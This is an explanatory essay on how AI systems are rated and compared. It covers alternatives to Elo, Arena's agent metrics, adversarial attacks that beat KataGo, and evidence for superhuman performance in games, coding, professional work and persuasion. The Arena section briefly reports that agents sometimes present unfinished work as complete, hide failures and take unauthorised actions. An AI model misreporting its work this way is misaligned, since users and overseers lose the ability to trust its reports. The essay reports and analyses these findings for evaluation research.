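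Huang and colleagues similarly attribute MT-Bench's stability in the deletion test to its 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters. But MT-Bench also compares only six models, with about 220 votes per pair, while the Arena data had 64 models and about 29 votes per pair. When a judge model replaced the experts, changing MT-Bench's leader still required deleting 1.7% of the votes, far more than the 0.003% on Arena, so the raters' expertise can't fully explain the stability.

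If expert raters did widen gaps among the best models, they could make up for being scarce and expensive. Widening a gap from 10 points to 30 cuts the number of decisive votes needed to detect it from about 9,500 to about 1,100.

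## Would another rating method repair these faults?

Other rating methods can repair most of these faults, but each method usually repairs only one or two. Methods that give each competitor more numbers can represent cycles, and methods that weight opponents differently can cancel the effect of copies. These methods usually need more data or produce scores that no longer translate into a win rate. Few of them have predicted votes on language models better than ordinary ratings do.

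### Extra numbers for cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues keep the Elo rating and add some numbers that describe a competitor's style. The simplest version of their method, multidimensional Elo, adds two, u and v:

log-odds of A beating B = (A's rating − B's rating) + (A's u × B's v − A's v × B's u)

The second bracket is antisymmetric, so swapping A and B reverses its sign. Without this property, A's chance of beating B and B's chance of beating A wouldn't add up to 100%.

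Two extra numbers each are enough to fit rock-paper-scissors. Suppose each move wins 90% of the time against the one it normally beats, which is log-odds of about 2.2. All three ratings can be zero, with these values of u and v:

| Move | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 0 |
| Scissors | 0 | 2.2 |
| Paper | −1 | −2.2 |

For rock against scissors, the formula gives 1 × 2.2 − 0 × 0 = 2.2. For scissors against paper it gives 0 × (−2.2) − 2.2 × (−1) = 2.2, and for paper against rock (−1) × 0 − (−2.2) × 1 = 2.2. The first move in each pair therefore has a predicted 90% chance of winning, whereas ordinary Elo predicts 50%.

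Balduzzi and colleagues tried the method on seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival Go program, Zen. Three of the eight programs formed a cycle, including one AlphaGo version with a value network, which judges positions, and another with a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Contest | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
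| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gave the wrong favourite in two of the three contests. The other method fits better, but this is weak evidence for it because it uses 24 numbers, three for each of eight programs, to describe only 28 win rates.

The disc model of Bertrand and colleagues drops the separate rating and predicts results from u and v alone, or from several such pairs of numbers. If the players form no cycle, u and v can be converted into a strength and a consistency:

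log-odds of A beating B = A's consistency × B's consistency × (A's strength − B's strength)

This fits the earlier example in which A beats both B and C 55% of the time, B beats C 95% of the time, and Elo wrongly puts B first. One solution gives A, B and C strengths of 2, 1 and 0, and consistencies of about 0.08, 2.43 and 1.21. A ranks first, and its low consistency keeps all its contests close to even. The order of the strengths is meaningful, but strengths of 1.5, 1 and 0 fit equally well with different consistencies, so the gaps between them don't have a fixed meaning as Elo gaps do.

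Bertrand and colleagues compared the disc model with Elo by hiding 20% of the win rates in tables from many games and predicting them. The disc model improved most on Elo in games known for cycles, such as a simplified form of poker, and on average it also beat multidimensional Elo. When the results were pure noise, using more numbers to rate each player made the predictions worse. It also didn't improve predictions for Connect Four, and the team couldn't explain why.

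One pair of numbers may not be enough. In an artificial game that was half Elo and half cyclic, the mean squared error was 0.036 for Elo, 0.034 for the disc model with one pair and 0.0025 with two. The method also needs many contests per pair of players. In 4.7 million online chess games, the fitted model did not become fully transitive until the team limited the data to pairs of players who had met more than 80 times.

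Arena has about 100 votes per possible pair, which is only partly enough to support such a model. It may not need one, since models with extra numbers did almost no better on its votes. People can also still manipulate multidimensional Elo by adding copies of competitors, as Lanctot and colleagues note.

### Weighting opponents to cancel copies

Nash averaging, also from Balduzzi and colleagues, scores a competitor by its average log-odds of beating a chosen mix of opponents, instead of averaging over all opponents. The mix comes from a Nash equilibrium of an imaginary game. Two players each choose a competitor, or a random mixture of competitors, and each player's payoff is the log-odds that their choice beats the other's. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly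 across competitors.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium weight of each move is one-third. If a second scissors is added, rock and paper still have weights of one-third, and each scissors has a weight of one-sixth. Every score stays at zero, whereas under Elo the second scissors raised rock's rating to 72 points above that of scissors.

If one competitor beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and the score of every other competitor depends only on results against the leader. That discards most of the data. Arena's leader in late 2026 had about ten votes per opponent, so the resulting scores would be almost useless. An operator could fill the gaps with win rates from a Bradley-Terry fit, but the order would then be the Bradley-Terry order.

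A small change in the results can also move the scores a lot. In an example based on one from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C has a tiny edge over A, the results form a cycle and all three scores are equal. If A has the tiny edge, all the weight moves to A, and B drops the equivalent of about 260 Elo points below A and C. A few votes between A and C could decide whether B ties for first or finishes far behind. This would be a serious problem at the top of Arena, where many pairs are nearly even.

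Every competitor with some weight in the equilibrium gets the same score, so ties for first place are common. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied a version of the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, several agents tied for first. They also warn that the method doesn't let users choose the weights, though users may have good reasons to prefer different ones.

### A game with prompts as well as models

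Copies of prompts distort ratings too. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) extends the imaginary game to three players. The king picks a model, and the rebel picks a rival to it. The third player picks a prompt and scores higher when the prompt clearly separates the two answers. The rebel incurs a penalty for choosing the king's model. A model's rating depends on how well it would do for the king if the other two players kept to their equilibrium choices.

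A game with three players can have many equilibria that give different ratings, so Liu and colleagues needed a rule for choosing one. The usual rule, which prefers evenly spread weights, fails here because it treats ten copies of a prompt as ten separate options. They devised a measure of spread that counts identical options as one and similar options as partly the same.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 17 models and 500 prompts from ArenaHard, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. At first, the new rankings were close to Elo's, with a few models moving one or two places. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the top model, did badly. With 250 copies, it had fallen well down the Elo ranking. It stayed first in the new rankings even with 500 copies, though in one of them it tied with two other models. They caution that a judge may favour its own answers, and the top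 model here was also the judge. That doesn't undermine the test of copied prompts, because it compared rankings based on the same judge's verdicts.

The method needs a verdict on every pair of models for every prompt. With eight verdicts per comparison, comparing 17 models on 500 prompts takes at least 544,000 verdicts. Arena usually gets one vote on each prompt, so a leaderboard that used this method would have to rely on judge models and accept their preferences.

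Whether repeated prompts should stop counting is also debatable. If half of all users want help with code, the many similar coding prompts reflect real demand, and a rating that ignores the repetition describes the average user's experience less well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory, but they argue that it gives developers better incentives. In their simulation, developers who built models to maximise Elo kept improving whichever skill the prompts tested most, while those who maximised the new rating improved a wider range of skills. Neither experiment tested whether the new ratings predict unseen votes better.

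### Win rates that don't add up

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, address the near-copies whose direct contests are more lopsided than their scores imply. Each model's performance varies around its score, and the performances of two models can vary together:

log-odds of A beating B = (A's score − B's score) / √(A's variance + B's variance − 2 × covariance)

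The more closely two models' performances vary together, the smaller the divisor and the more lopsided the predicted result.

The team fitted 30 versions of the statistical model to 1,374,996 Arena votes on 129 AI systems. A separate covariance for every pair of systems would have required thousands of extra numbers, so they calculated the covariances from four numbers per system. They also gave each pair its own tendency to tie, calculated from up to 20 numbers per system. The version they used to rank the systems has more than 3,200 numbers, and the votes compared 3,455 different pairs.

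The highest-ranked models kept stable positions across the team's versions, but the order lower down varied more. Including covariance changed the order more than any other choice. However, Ameli and colleagues credit the better fit and predictions mainly to the treatment of ties, where older formulas had errors of more than 10%. Their results therefore support modeling ties more strongly than adopting the covariance ranking, since a changed order isn't necessarily more accurate. The much simpler multipliers for related models hardly changed Arena's ranking.

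*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) keeps one number per competitor but learns the curve that turns rating gaps into win rates. The curve can have any shape, provided that a larger gap never implies a lower win rate and that equally rated competitors each win half the time. The method first fits ordinary ratings, then sorts the pairs of competitors by rating gap. If the higher-rated competitor won 75% of the time at a 200-point gap but only 70% at a 300-point gap, the method merges the two groups and assigns both their average win rate. It can then refit the ratings to the new curve, refit the curve to the new ratings, and so on.

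By staying flat over larger gaps, a learned curve can fit some results that break additivity, but still not those that break strong transitivity.

Yamasaki tested predictions for pairs left out of the fit. The learned curve improved predictions for English football and American baseball when only a small share of the pairs was available for fitting. For men's tennis, where only 2,522 of the 104,196 possible pairs among 457 players had met, it helped over a wider range of shares. Some of the gains on small datasets probably have little to do with the shape of the curve. The ordinary fit tends to produce extreme ratings when data are scarce, and averaging neighbouring groups makes its predictions less extreme.

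Repeating the steps too often made predictions worse, so Yamasaki used cross-validation to choose when to stop. A flat stretch in the curve means that a difference of 100 points can change the predicted win rate in one part of the scale but not in another, so Yamasaki recommends ranking competitors by their average predicted win rate instead of their ratings. The tests didn't include votes on language models.

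### When one ranking can't suit everyone

A better curve can't help if the votes don't contain the relevant information. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f, and the other 40% from f to a. In another, users have ten different rankings that together produce the same win rate for every pair as in the first. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives both populations the same ranking, with a, b and c at the top.

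In the population with ten rankings, everyone's favourite is in the top three, but in the divided population, the top three are the three models that 40% of users like least. A platform that collects only one vote from each person can't distinguish the two populations, however many people vote.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a condition called local stability. A list of the top k models is stable if no more than 1/k of users prefer any one model outside the list to every model on it. For a top three, the limit is one-third. In the divided population, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, so that list is unstable, but a list of a, b and f is stable.

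The method builds a list of models in rounds. In each round, users compare models, and the method identifies the users whom the list doesn't yet represent well and adds models that suit them. The number of comparisons each user must make grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list. Most Arena voters cast so few votes that they would leave before a platform had enough comparisons from them. The method also has to choose each pair based on the user's earlier answers, so it can't run on votes Arena has already collected.

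The theoretical guarantee is weak. For a single list of length k, it allows the share of dissatisfied users to reach about 16/k, which is over 100% for a top ten and so rules nothing out. The guarantee for a full ranking is about four times weaker.

The method did much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading Arena models and simulated users whose preferences followed the rankings in 20 categories of prompts. When users within a category mostly agreed, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five were unstable, while both versions of the new method produced stable lists at every length. When users within a category varied widely, the Bradley-Terry lists were stable too. The experiment assumed that each person's preferences match one category, although the same person may ask for both code and poems.

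Such a leaderboard is useful to someone who plans to try several models, but its ranking doesn't predict which model will win a vote. Even if f ranked in the top three of the divided population, it would still lose 60% of its contests against every other model.

A platform could instead publish several rankings. Moondra (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. At one threshold for how well a ranking must match a vote, five rankings covered more than 96% of votes, compared with 21% for a single ranking. Voters agreed much more within a language than across languages.

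The contrast between one ranking and five may be exaggerated. In Moondra's single ranking, none of the top 50 models had more than a 53% chance of beating another, but Arena's published scores imply a larger gap even between its first and twentieth models. Five rankings also have more freedom to fit the votes than one, and each rests on fewer votes. Still, a user who knows which language they need loses nothing by looking at a ranking for that language, provided it has enough votes.

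### Scales built from task results

Some scales avoid contests between models altogether and use results on tasks with known answers. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index, which it described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). The index gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

log-odds of a correct answer = slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty)

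This is nearly the Bradley-Terry formula with a benchmark as the opponent. Models that never took the same benchmark can still share a scale if other models took both benchmarks, and the formula predicts how a model will do on a benchmark it hasn't taken. The raters' taste no longer matters when a task has a fixed answer.

But one number still ranks all the models. As long as every slope is positive, a model with higher capability must do better on every benchmark. Suppose model X scores 80% on coding and 60% on mathematics, and model Y scores the reverse. No pair of capability values can reproduce these scores. Balduzzi and colleagues showed that a simpler scale, in which a score equals skill minus difficulty, fits if and only if the gap between any two systems is the same on every task. Epoch AI's slopes let the size of the gap vary, but the same system must still lead on every task.

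A fixed set of tasks also becomes less informative as models approach a perfect score. On a test with 1,000 questions, going from 990 correct answers to 999 multiplies the odds by about ten, so it raises estimated capability as much as going from 500 to 910. The higher estimate depends on nine questions, some of which may have faulty answer keys. If a model answers everything correctly, the best-fitting capability is infinite. Harder benchmarks solve this temporarily, but connecting their results to the old ones requires enough models that have taken both tests.

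METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. It fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Unlike an Elo rating, a time horizon of two hours has meaning without reference to any other model.

The time horizon assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. It also depends on the chosen success rate, because some models' success falls more steeply with task length than others'. One model could have a horizon of four hours at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, while another has a horizon of two hours at 50% and 30 minutes at 80%. The first model would rank higher at 50% but lower at 80%, so a single number may not settle the order here either. When a model completes nearly all the longest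 tasks, its horizon has to be extrapolated. Adding longer tasks is expensive, since someone has to spend a week on a week-long task to time it.

### Arena's measures for agents

Arena no longer uses Bradley-Terry scores for its main agent ranking. According to Arena, the site gives each session to a randomly chosen model and records what happens, so differences between users and tasks should average out. The site handled 160,480 tasks in one week. A model's score is its average result minus that of the average model, and more recent sessions count for more.

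In November 2026 the score was the plain average of four measures, which Arena lists as follows:

- how often users confirm that a task is complete
- whether users express more praise than complaints
- whether the model's next response is satisfactory after a user corrects it
- how reliably the model uses the command line

This design makes no assumption about who beats whom, so cycles can't distort it. Copies also have less effect. Suppose four models succeed on 60% of tasks on average, and one of them succeeds on 70%, for a score of 10 points above average. Adding an exact copy of that model raises the average to 62%, which lowers every model's score by 2 points and leaves their order unchanged. A copy still gives the model another chance at a lucky score.

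Random assignment doesn't make every measure fair. The measure of how well a model accepts corrections counts only tasks on which a user corrected it. If a strong model needs correcting only on the hardest tasks, it may look worse on this measure than a weak model that also needs correcting on easy ones. Weighting the measures equally is also a choice, since the data don't show that praise matters as much as completing the task.

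Users can also be wrong about whether a task is complete. Arena found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as finished, which could lead users to confirm it as complete. A model that hides its failures well could therefore do better on the main ranking than one that admits them. Arena now has a separate index for false claims of completion, unauthorised actions, and statements wrongly attributed to the user.

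## Can a relative rating certify performance above the human level?

If people and an AI system are rated on the same scale, a rating can be good evidence that the system beats the best of those people on average. It can't show that nobody can beat the system, and it measures very large gaps poorly. Arena has no human entrants, so its ratings can't place any model above or below people.

Someone who calls a system superhuman could be making any of these claims:

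- It beats the best humans on average.
- No human can beat it.
- It is a stated distance above the best humans, such as 500 rating points.
- It does better work than humans where no contest has a clear winner, as in writing a report.

Each claim needs different evidence, and a system can meet one and fail another.

### Beating the best humans on average

The simplest evidence that a program plays above the human level is a match against a top human player. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016 and won a match against Ke Jie the next year (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2020). The score against Lee is weak statistical evidence by itself, since a program exactly as good as Lee would have a 19% chance of winning at least four of the five games.

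A much larger record comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game. Two players move armies around a grid, see only the area near their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained for seven days on four GPUs, entirely through games against itself. From 8 April to 8 June 2026, the agent played on the game's public ladder, where the site chose its opponents. It used two accounts but the same fixed weights throughout.

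It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. The table covers its games against people. The last two rows are for the two highest-rated humans, Mithraaaa and shimatetsu, and include games up to 20 September.

| Human opponents | Wins | Losses | Win rate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated below 80 | 306 | 40 | 88.4% | 85% |
| Rated 80 to 89 | 198 | 37 | 84.3% | 79% |
| Rated 90 to 99 | 263 | 67 | 79.7% | 75% |
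| Rated 100 or more | 110 | 48 | 69.6% | 63% |
| Mithraaaa | 189 | 67 | 73.8% | 68% |
| shimatetsu | 32 | 18 | 64.0% | 51% |

Chance can't plausibly explain the agent's record of 189 to 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the ladder's players regard as the best of all time. The record against shimatetsu is weaker evidence. The agent led 25 to 17 within the two-month period, and an evenly matched agent would do at least as well about 14% of the time. Including the eight games played afterward, of which the agent won seven, lowers that figure to 3.2%.

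These direct results don't depend on any rating formula. Ratings are needed only to compare the agent with the thousands of people it rarely or never met. The agent was first in all ten of the site's weekly standings, but the site's displayed rating is a player's estimated skill minus three times the uncertainty of that estimate. Someone who has played more games therefore gets a higher displayed rating than an equally good player with fewer. The agent had 1,147 games, and nobody else in the top ten had more than 403.

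Straka and colleagues recalculated Elo ratings from all 173,776 ranked games in the period, starting all 14,616 players at 1500. To measure the uncertainty, they resampled whole days of results 20,000 times and counted how often at least one human ended with a rating at least as high as the agent's.

| K | Recent games a rating mostly reflects | Agent's lead | Chance that someone rates as high | Same, among players with 100 or more games |
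|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 40 | 154 points | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20 | About 20 | 137 points | 6% | 3% |
| 40 | About 10 | 156 points | 25% | 11% |

The lead hardly depends on K, but the chance of a rival rises from 0.3% to 25%. With K at 40, a rating reflects only about ten recent games, so a short winning streak can put almost anyone on top. The 25% therefore mostly measures how noisy such ratings are, not the chance that a better human was on the ladder.

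The answer also depends on how the rating system treats inactive players. Under OpenSkill, a system like TrueSkill that records an uncertainty for each player, the agent had a 98% to 99% chance of being better than all 571 humans with at least 100 games. When Straka and colleagues let the uncertainty grow while a player was away, that chance fell to between 65% and 72%. Nobody had beaten the agent in the meantime, and the chance fell only because the calculation now allowed that someone who had stopped playing could have become much better.

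This is a strong case that the agent beats the best active players on average at the ladder's pace of two turns a second. The agent typically chose a move in 32 milliseconds. People might do better against it in a slower game, but the ladder results can't show how much better.

### A high average and a fatal weakness

The Generals.io agent lost 192 of its 1,069 games against people, so the strict claim that no human can beat it is false. A more reasonable claim is that no human can win most of their games against a system. A rating can't establish this either, because it averages over opponents. If a program wins 99% of its games against each of 999 opponents but only 3% against one more built to beat it, its average win rate over all 1,000 is still 98.9%.

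A program's exploitability is how badly it does against the opponent best suited to beat it. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, does very well on average but is also very exploitable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo by having it play a frozen copy over and over. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The team could run that network on any position, but the attack didn't use its weights.

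The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. Once KataGo was given a simple rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. The team then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo and found a deeper weakness. This attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

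| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. It still lost most of its games when it searched 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

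Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and the attacker is bad at Go. KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker, so no single set of ratings can predict all three results. Ordinary games between strong players would never reveal the problem, because none of those players plays like the attacker.

People can exploit the same weakness. One member of the team, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then played a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. The expert won more than 90% of the games, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. So the program could be rated far above every human and still lose to one nearly every time.

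### Three defences for KataGo

Developers can easily train a program to resist a known attack. KataGo's developers began including positions with rings in its training games in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of its games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three broader defences by training new attackers against each. The first was KataGo's continued training on positions from known attacks. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. The third was a new Go program built on a transformer, in case the weakness came from the different type of neural network that KataGo uses.

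| Defence | Positions the defender searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attacks, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't legally recapture. All the other attackers in the table used some form of the ring. Tseng and colleagues note that the variations look much alike to a human and are equally easy to handle, but each could defeat a program trained against the others.

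The defences made attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of its games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions. But that attacker was trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defender. The last round's attacker, trained with 26% as much, still won 42% of its games when the defender searched far more than 4,096 positions. The transformer program is also weaker than KataGo, reaching roughly the level of top humans when it searches 32,768 positions. These results are from 2024, so they don't show whether current versions of KataGo have the same weakness.

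A successful attack sets a lower bound on exploitability, so a 97% win rate proves that the best-suited opponent wins at least about that often. A failed attack doesn't set an upper bound, because a better one might exist. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only for small games, and Go, with about 10^172 possible positions, is too large.

Long public use isn't much reassurance either. Many professionals and enthusiasts used KataGo after its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their attack. This also limits what we can conclude from the Generals.io ladder. Mithraaaa played the agent 249 times in two months without finding a reliable way to win, which is some evidence that no easy one exists. But the agent's published record doesn't include games against a program trained to beat it.

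### How far above the best human?

A perfect score sets a lower limit on a rating gap but no upper limit. If a program wins all 100 games against the best human, the Elo formula fits best when the gap is infinite, which isn't a usable measurement. But a program with a true win rate of 97% would win all 100 games only about 5% of the time. With 95% confidence, then, the true rate is at least about 97%, and the gap is at least about 600 points.

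| Wins in a row | 95% lower bound on the win rate | Smallest rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 79% | 235 points |
| 100 | 97.0% | 607 points |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 1,009 points |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 1,409 points |

The first row applies to the agent's 13 wins in 13 rated games against Human.exe, previously the strongest Generals.io program written without machine learning. Demonstrating a lead 400 points larger takes ten times as many wins, which soon becomes impractical against human champions, since few would agree to play through 1,000 straight losses.

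Measuring a gap is easier when the human sometimes wins. The Generals.io agent's record against Mithraaaa corresponds to a lead of about 180 points, and at least about 130 with 95% confidence. Its lead over shimatetsu is about 100 points but could be as small as 7. Straka and colleagues estimated the rating, on the site's own scale, at which an opponent would win half its games against the agent. The estimate was 132 (interval 120 to 151) using all human opponents and 123 (interval 108 to 217) using only those rated 90 or more. The best humans the agent faced peaked at about 109, so both estimates extrapolate beyond the rating of anyone who played. The wider interval does not rule out that the agent and the best human are equal.

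Giving the human a head start, such as extra stones in Go, would make the match more even. But this would measure the gap in skill in stones, and converting that into Elo points requires assuming how many points a stone is worth at that level.

### Chains of machines

Rating lists put the strongest chess engines further above the best humans than 100 straight wins would support. These ratings come from chains of opponents. People played early engines, later engines beat the early ones, and today's engines have beaten the later ones. The total gap is the sum of the rating differences along the chain, so it depends on additivity and on how well the old games between people and machines set the human end of the scale.

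Suppose engine A beats the best human in 76% of games, and engines B, C and D each beat the one before at the same rate. A 76% win rate corresponds to a gap of 200 points, so D is rated 800 points above the human, who should win 1% of games against it. But B, C and D may be improved versions of A. On Arena, when versions of one language model were compared with each other, the log-odds of the better one winning were 1.37 times what their results against unrelated models implied. If the same were true of these engines, each of the last three gaps would be worth only about 146 points against an unrelated opponent such as the human. D's lead over the human would then be 638 points, and the human would win 2.5% of games.

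This error hardly affects the claim that D is stronger than any human, since the human would lose nearly every game in either case, but it does affect the claim that D is 800 points stronger, which almost nobody can check. Leaving draws aside, the human has a 63% chance of winning at least one of 100 games if the gap is 800 points, and a 10% chance if it is 1,200. A match with no human wins could therefore easily happen with either gap.

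### What another 400 points is worth

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains why equal gains in rating can differ greatly in practical value. Each 400-point gain multiplies a competitor's Bradley-Terry strength by ten. Strength has no built-in maximum, but the win rate against a particular person can't exceed 100%.

| Lead over the best human | Odds | Win rate | Gain from the last 400 points |
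|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 40.9 percentage points |
| 800 points | 100 to 1 | 99.0% | 8.1 |
| 1,200 points | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| 1,600 points | 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 0.09 |

Someone who only wants a program that beats people gains almost nothing after the first 800 points. Fogelson and colleagues observe that any cheap smartphone can now beat a world chess champion, so better engines no longer change that result. A higher rating still helps someone who enters engines in tournaments against other engines, because each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed rival by ten.

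The paper mainly examines whether developers who spend ever more on computation will keep their lead over developers on a fixed budget. It proves that the gap eventually disappears on any measure with an upper limit, provided that both keep benefiting from better hardware and methods. The gap may last forever if the measure has no upper limit. In several board games, Elo ratings have risen steadily as training computation multiplied, so the richer developer's lead in points would persist even though the two developers' programs could end up equally good at beating people.

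Ratings may also have a ceiling in practice. Fogelson and colleagues note that in some games Elo levelled off as programs spent more computation on each move. And if an opponent has even a tiny chance of playing perfectly from a side that can force a win, no program's odds against that opponent can exceed a certain limit.

A rating 500 points above humans describes a system's odds of beating them in one kind of contest. It doesn't mean that the system knows more by some fixed amount. Nor does it mean that going from 500 to 1,000 points above humans is as useful as going from zero to 500, since the usefulness of each gain depends on what the system is for.

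### Ranking models among human programmers

Most work doesn't produce a winner and a loser. Adding human answers to Arena would at least rate people on the same scale as the models, but voters who know less than both competitors could still miss important errors. A better test has either an objective result or raters who know enough to judge the work.

Programming contests have an objective result, since a program either passes the tests or fails. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CODEELO*, submitted language models' solutions to Codeforces and worked out where each model would have finished among the human entrants. If the model finishes in place m, its rating r is the number that satisfies

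m = sum over all humans of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − human's rating)/400))

Each term is one human's chance of beating the model. Suppose a contest has 1,000 human entrants, all rated 1500. A model that finishes 100th gets a rating of about 1882, because at that rating each human has a 10% chance of beating it.

This method places models directly on a human scale without any voters, but it measures the strongest models poorly. A model that finishes first in that contest gets a rating of about 2698, and one that finishes first among 10,000 such entrants gets about 3100. The rating depends on how many people the model beat, so a narrow win and an overwhelming one in the same field get the same rating.

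The choice of contests also matters, because a claim that a model beats the best programmers would need results from contests those programmers enter. Quan and colleagues used 54 contests from 2024 and left out the hardest division because most models at the time couldn't solve even its easiest problems. Of the 54, 46 were in divisions with an upper rating limit of 2100 or lower, so they weren't intended for the best humans. This selection was reasonable for models like OpenAI's o1-mini, whose rating of 1578 put it ahead of nearly 90% of human participants.

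Models also competed under different conditions from humans. Each model had eight tries at every problem, with the usual penalty for failed tries, and Quan and colleagues assumed that it submitted within the first minute. Human entrants lose points for taking longer. The rating therefore combines problem-solving skill with speed, which is fair for judging who would win the contest but less fair for judging who understands algorithms better.

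### Comparing professional work

Most professional work has no set of tests to pass. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of such work, from 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document, across 44 occupations. The people who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average, and a typical task takes an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same field compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average, far longer than an Arena vote.

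In the first results, from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. In updated results, several models were above 50%, and the best won or tied about 74%.

The 50% line counts a tie as a full success, so it doesn't test whether the model and the professionals are equal. An expected score counts a tie as half a win. A model that wins or ties 74% of comparisons could therefore have an expected score anywhere from 37%, if all of those were ties, to 74%, if all were wins. The low end would put it behind the professionals, and the high end would put it about 180 Elo points ahead. Finding the actual score requires separate counts of wins and ties.

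The comparison is also with one experienced professional per task, not the best in the field. A high score supports the claim that a model does better than a typical expert on clearly specified computer work. That claim doesn't cover jobs that involve physical work, conversations with colleagues, or finding out what the client really wants.

Experts can also be influenced by appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, since some models had recognisable habits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

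Expert comparisons are slow and expensive, so some evaluations use a judge model instead. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used one for GDPval tasks, and it matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. That is about as often as experts agree with each other, but with only 32 comparisons the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 84%. Agreement with experts on easier work also doesn't show whether a model's work is beyond what the judge can assess.

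### Measuring persuasion by its effect

A test can measure outcomes directly instead of asking who did better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to a text conversation about a British policy question with either an AI system or a human persuader. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group chatted about something unrelated. The table gives the shift in opinion relative to the control group.

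| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

This is a strong design for testing a claim about top humans. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in these comparisons had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

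However, the AI's lead depended on the conditions. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the team limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI is therefore more persuasive than experts when used as people normally would use it, but there is no sign that it argues better word for word. A single rating from the unrestricted contests would not have shown this difference.

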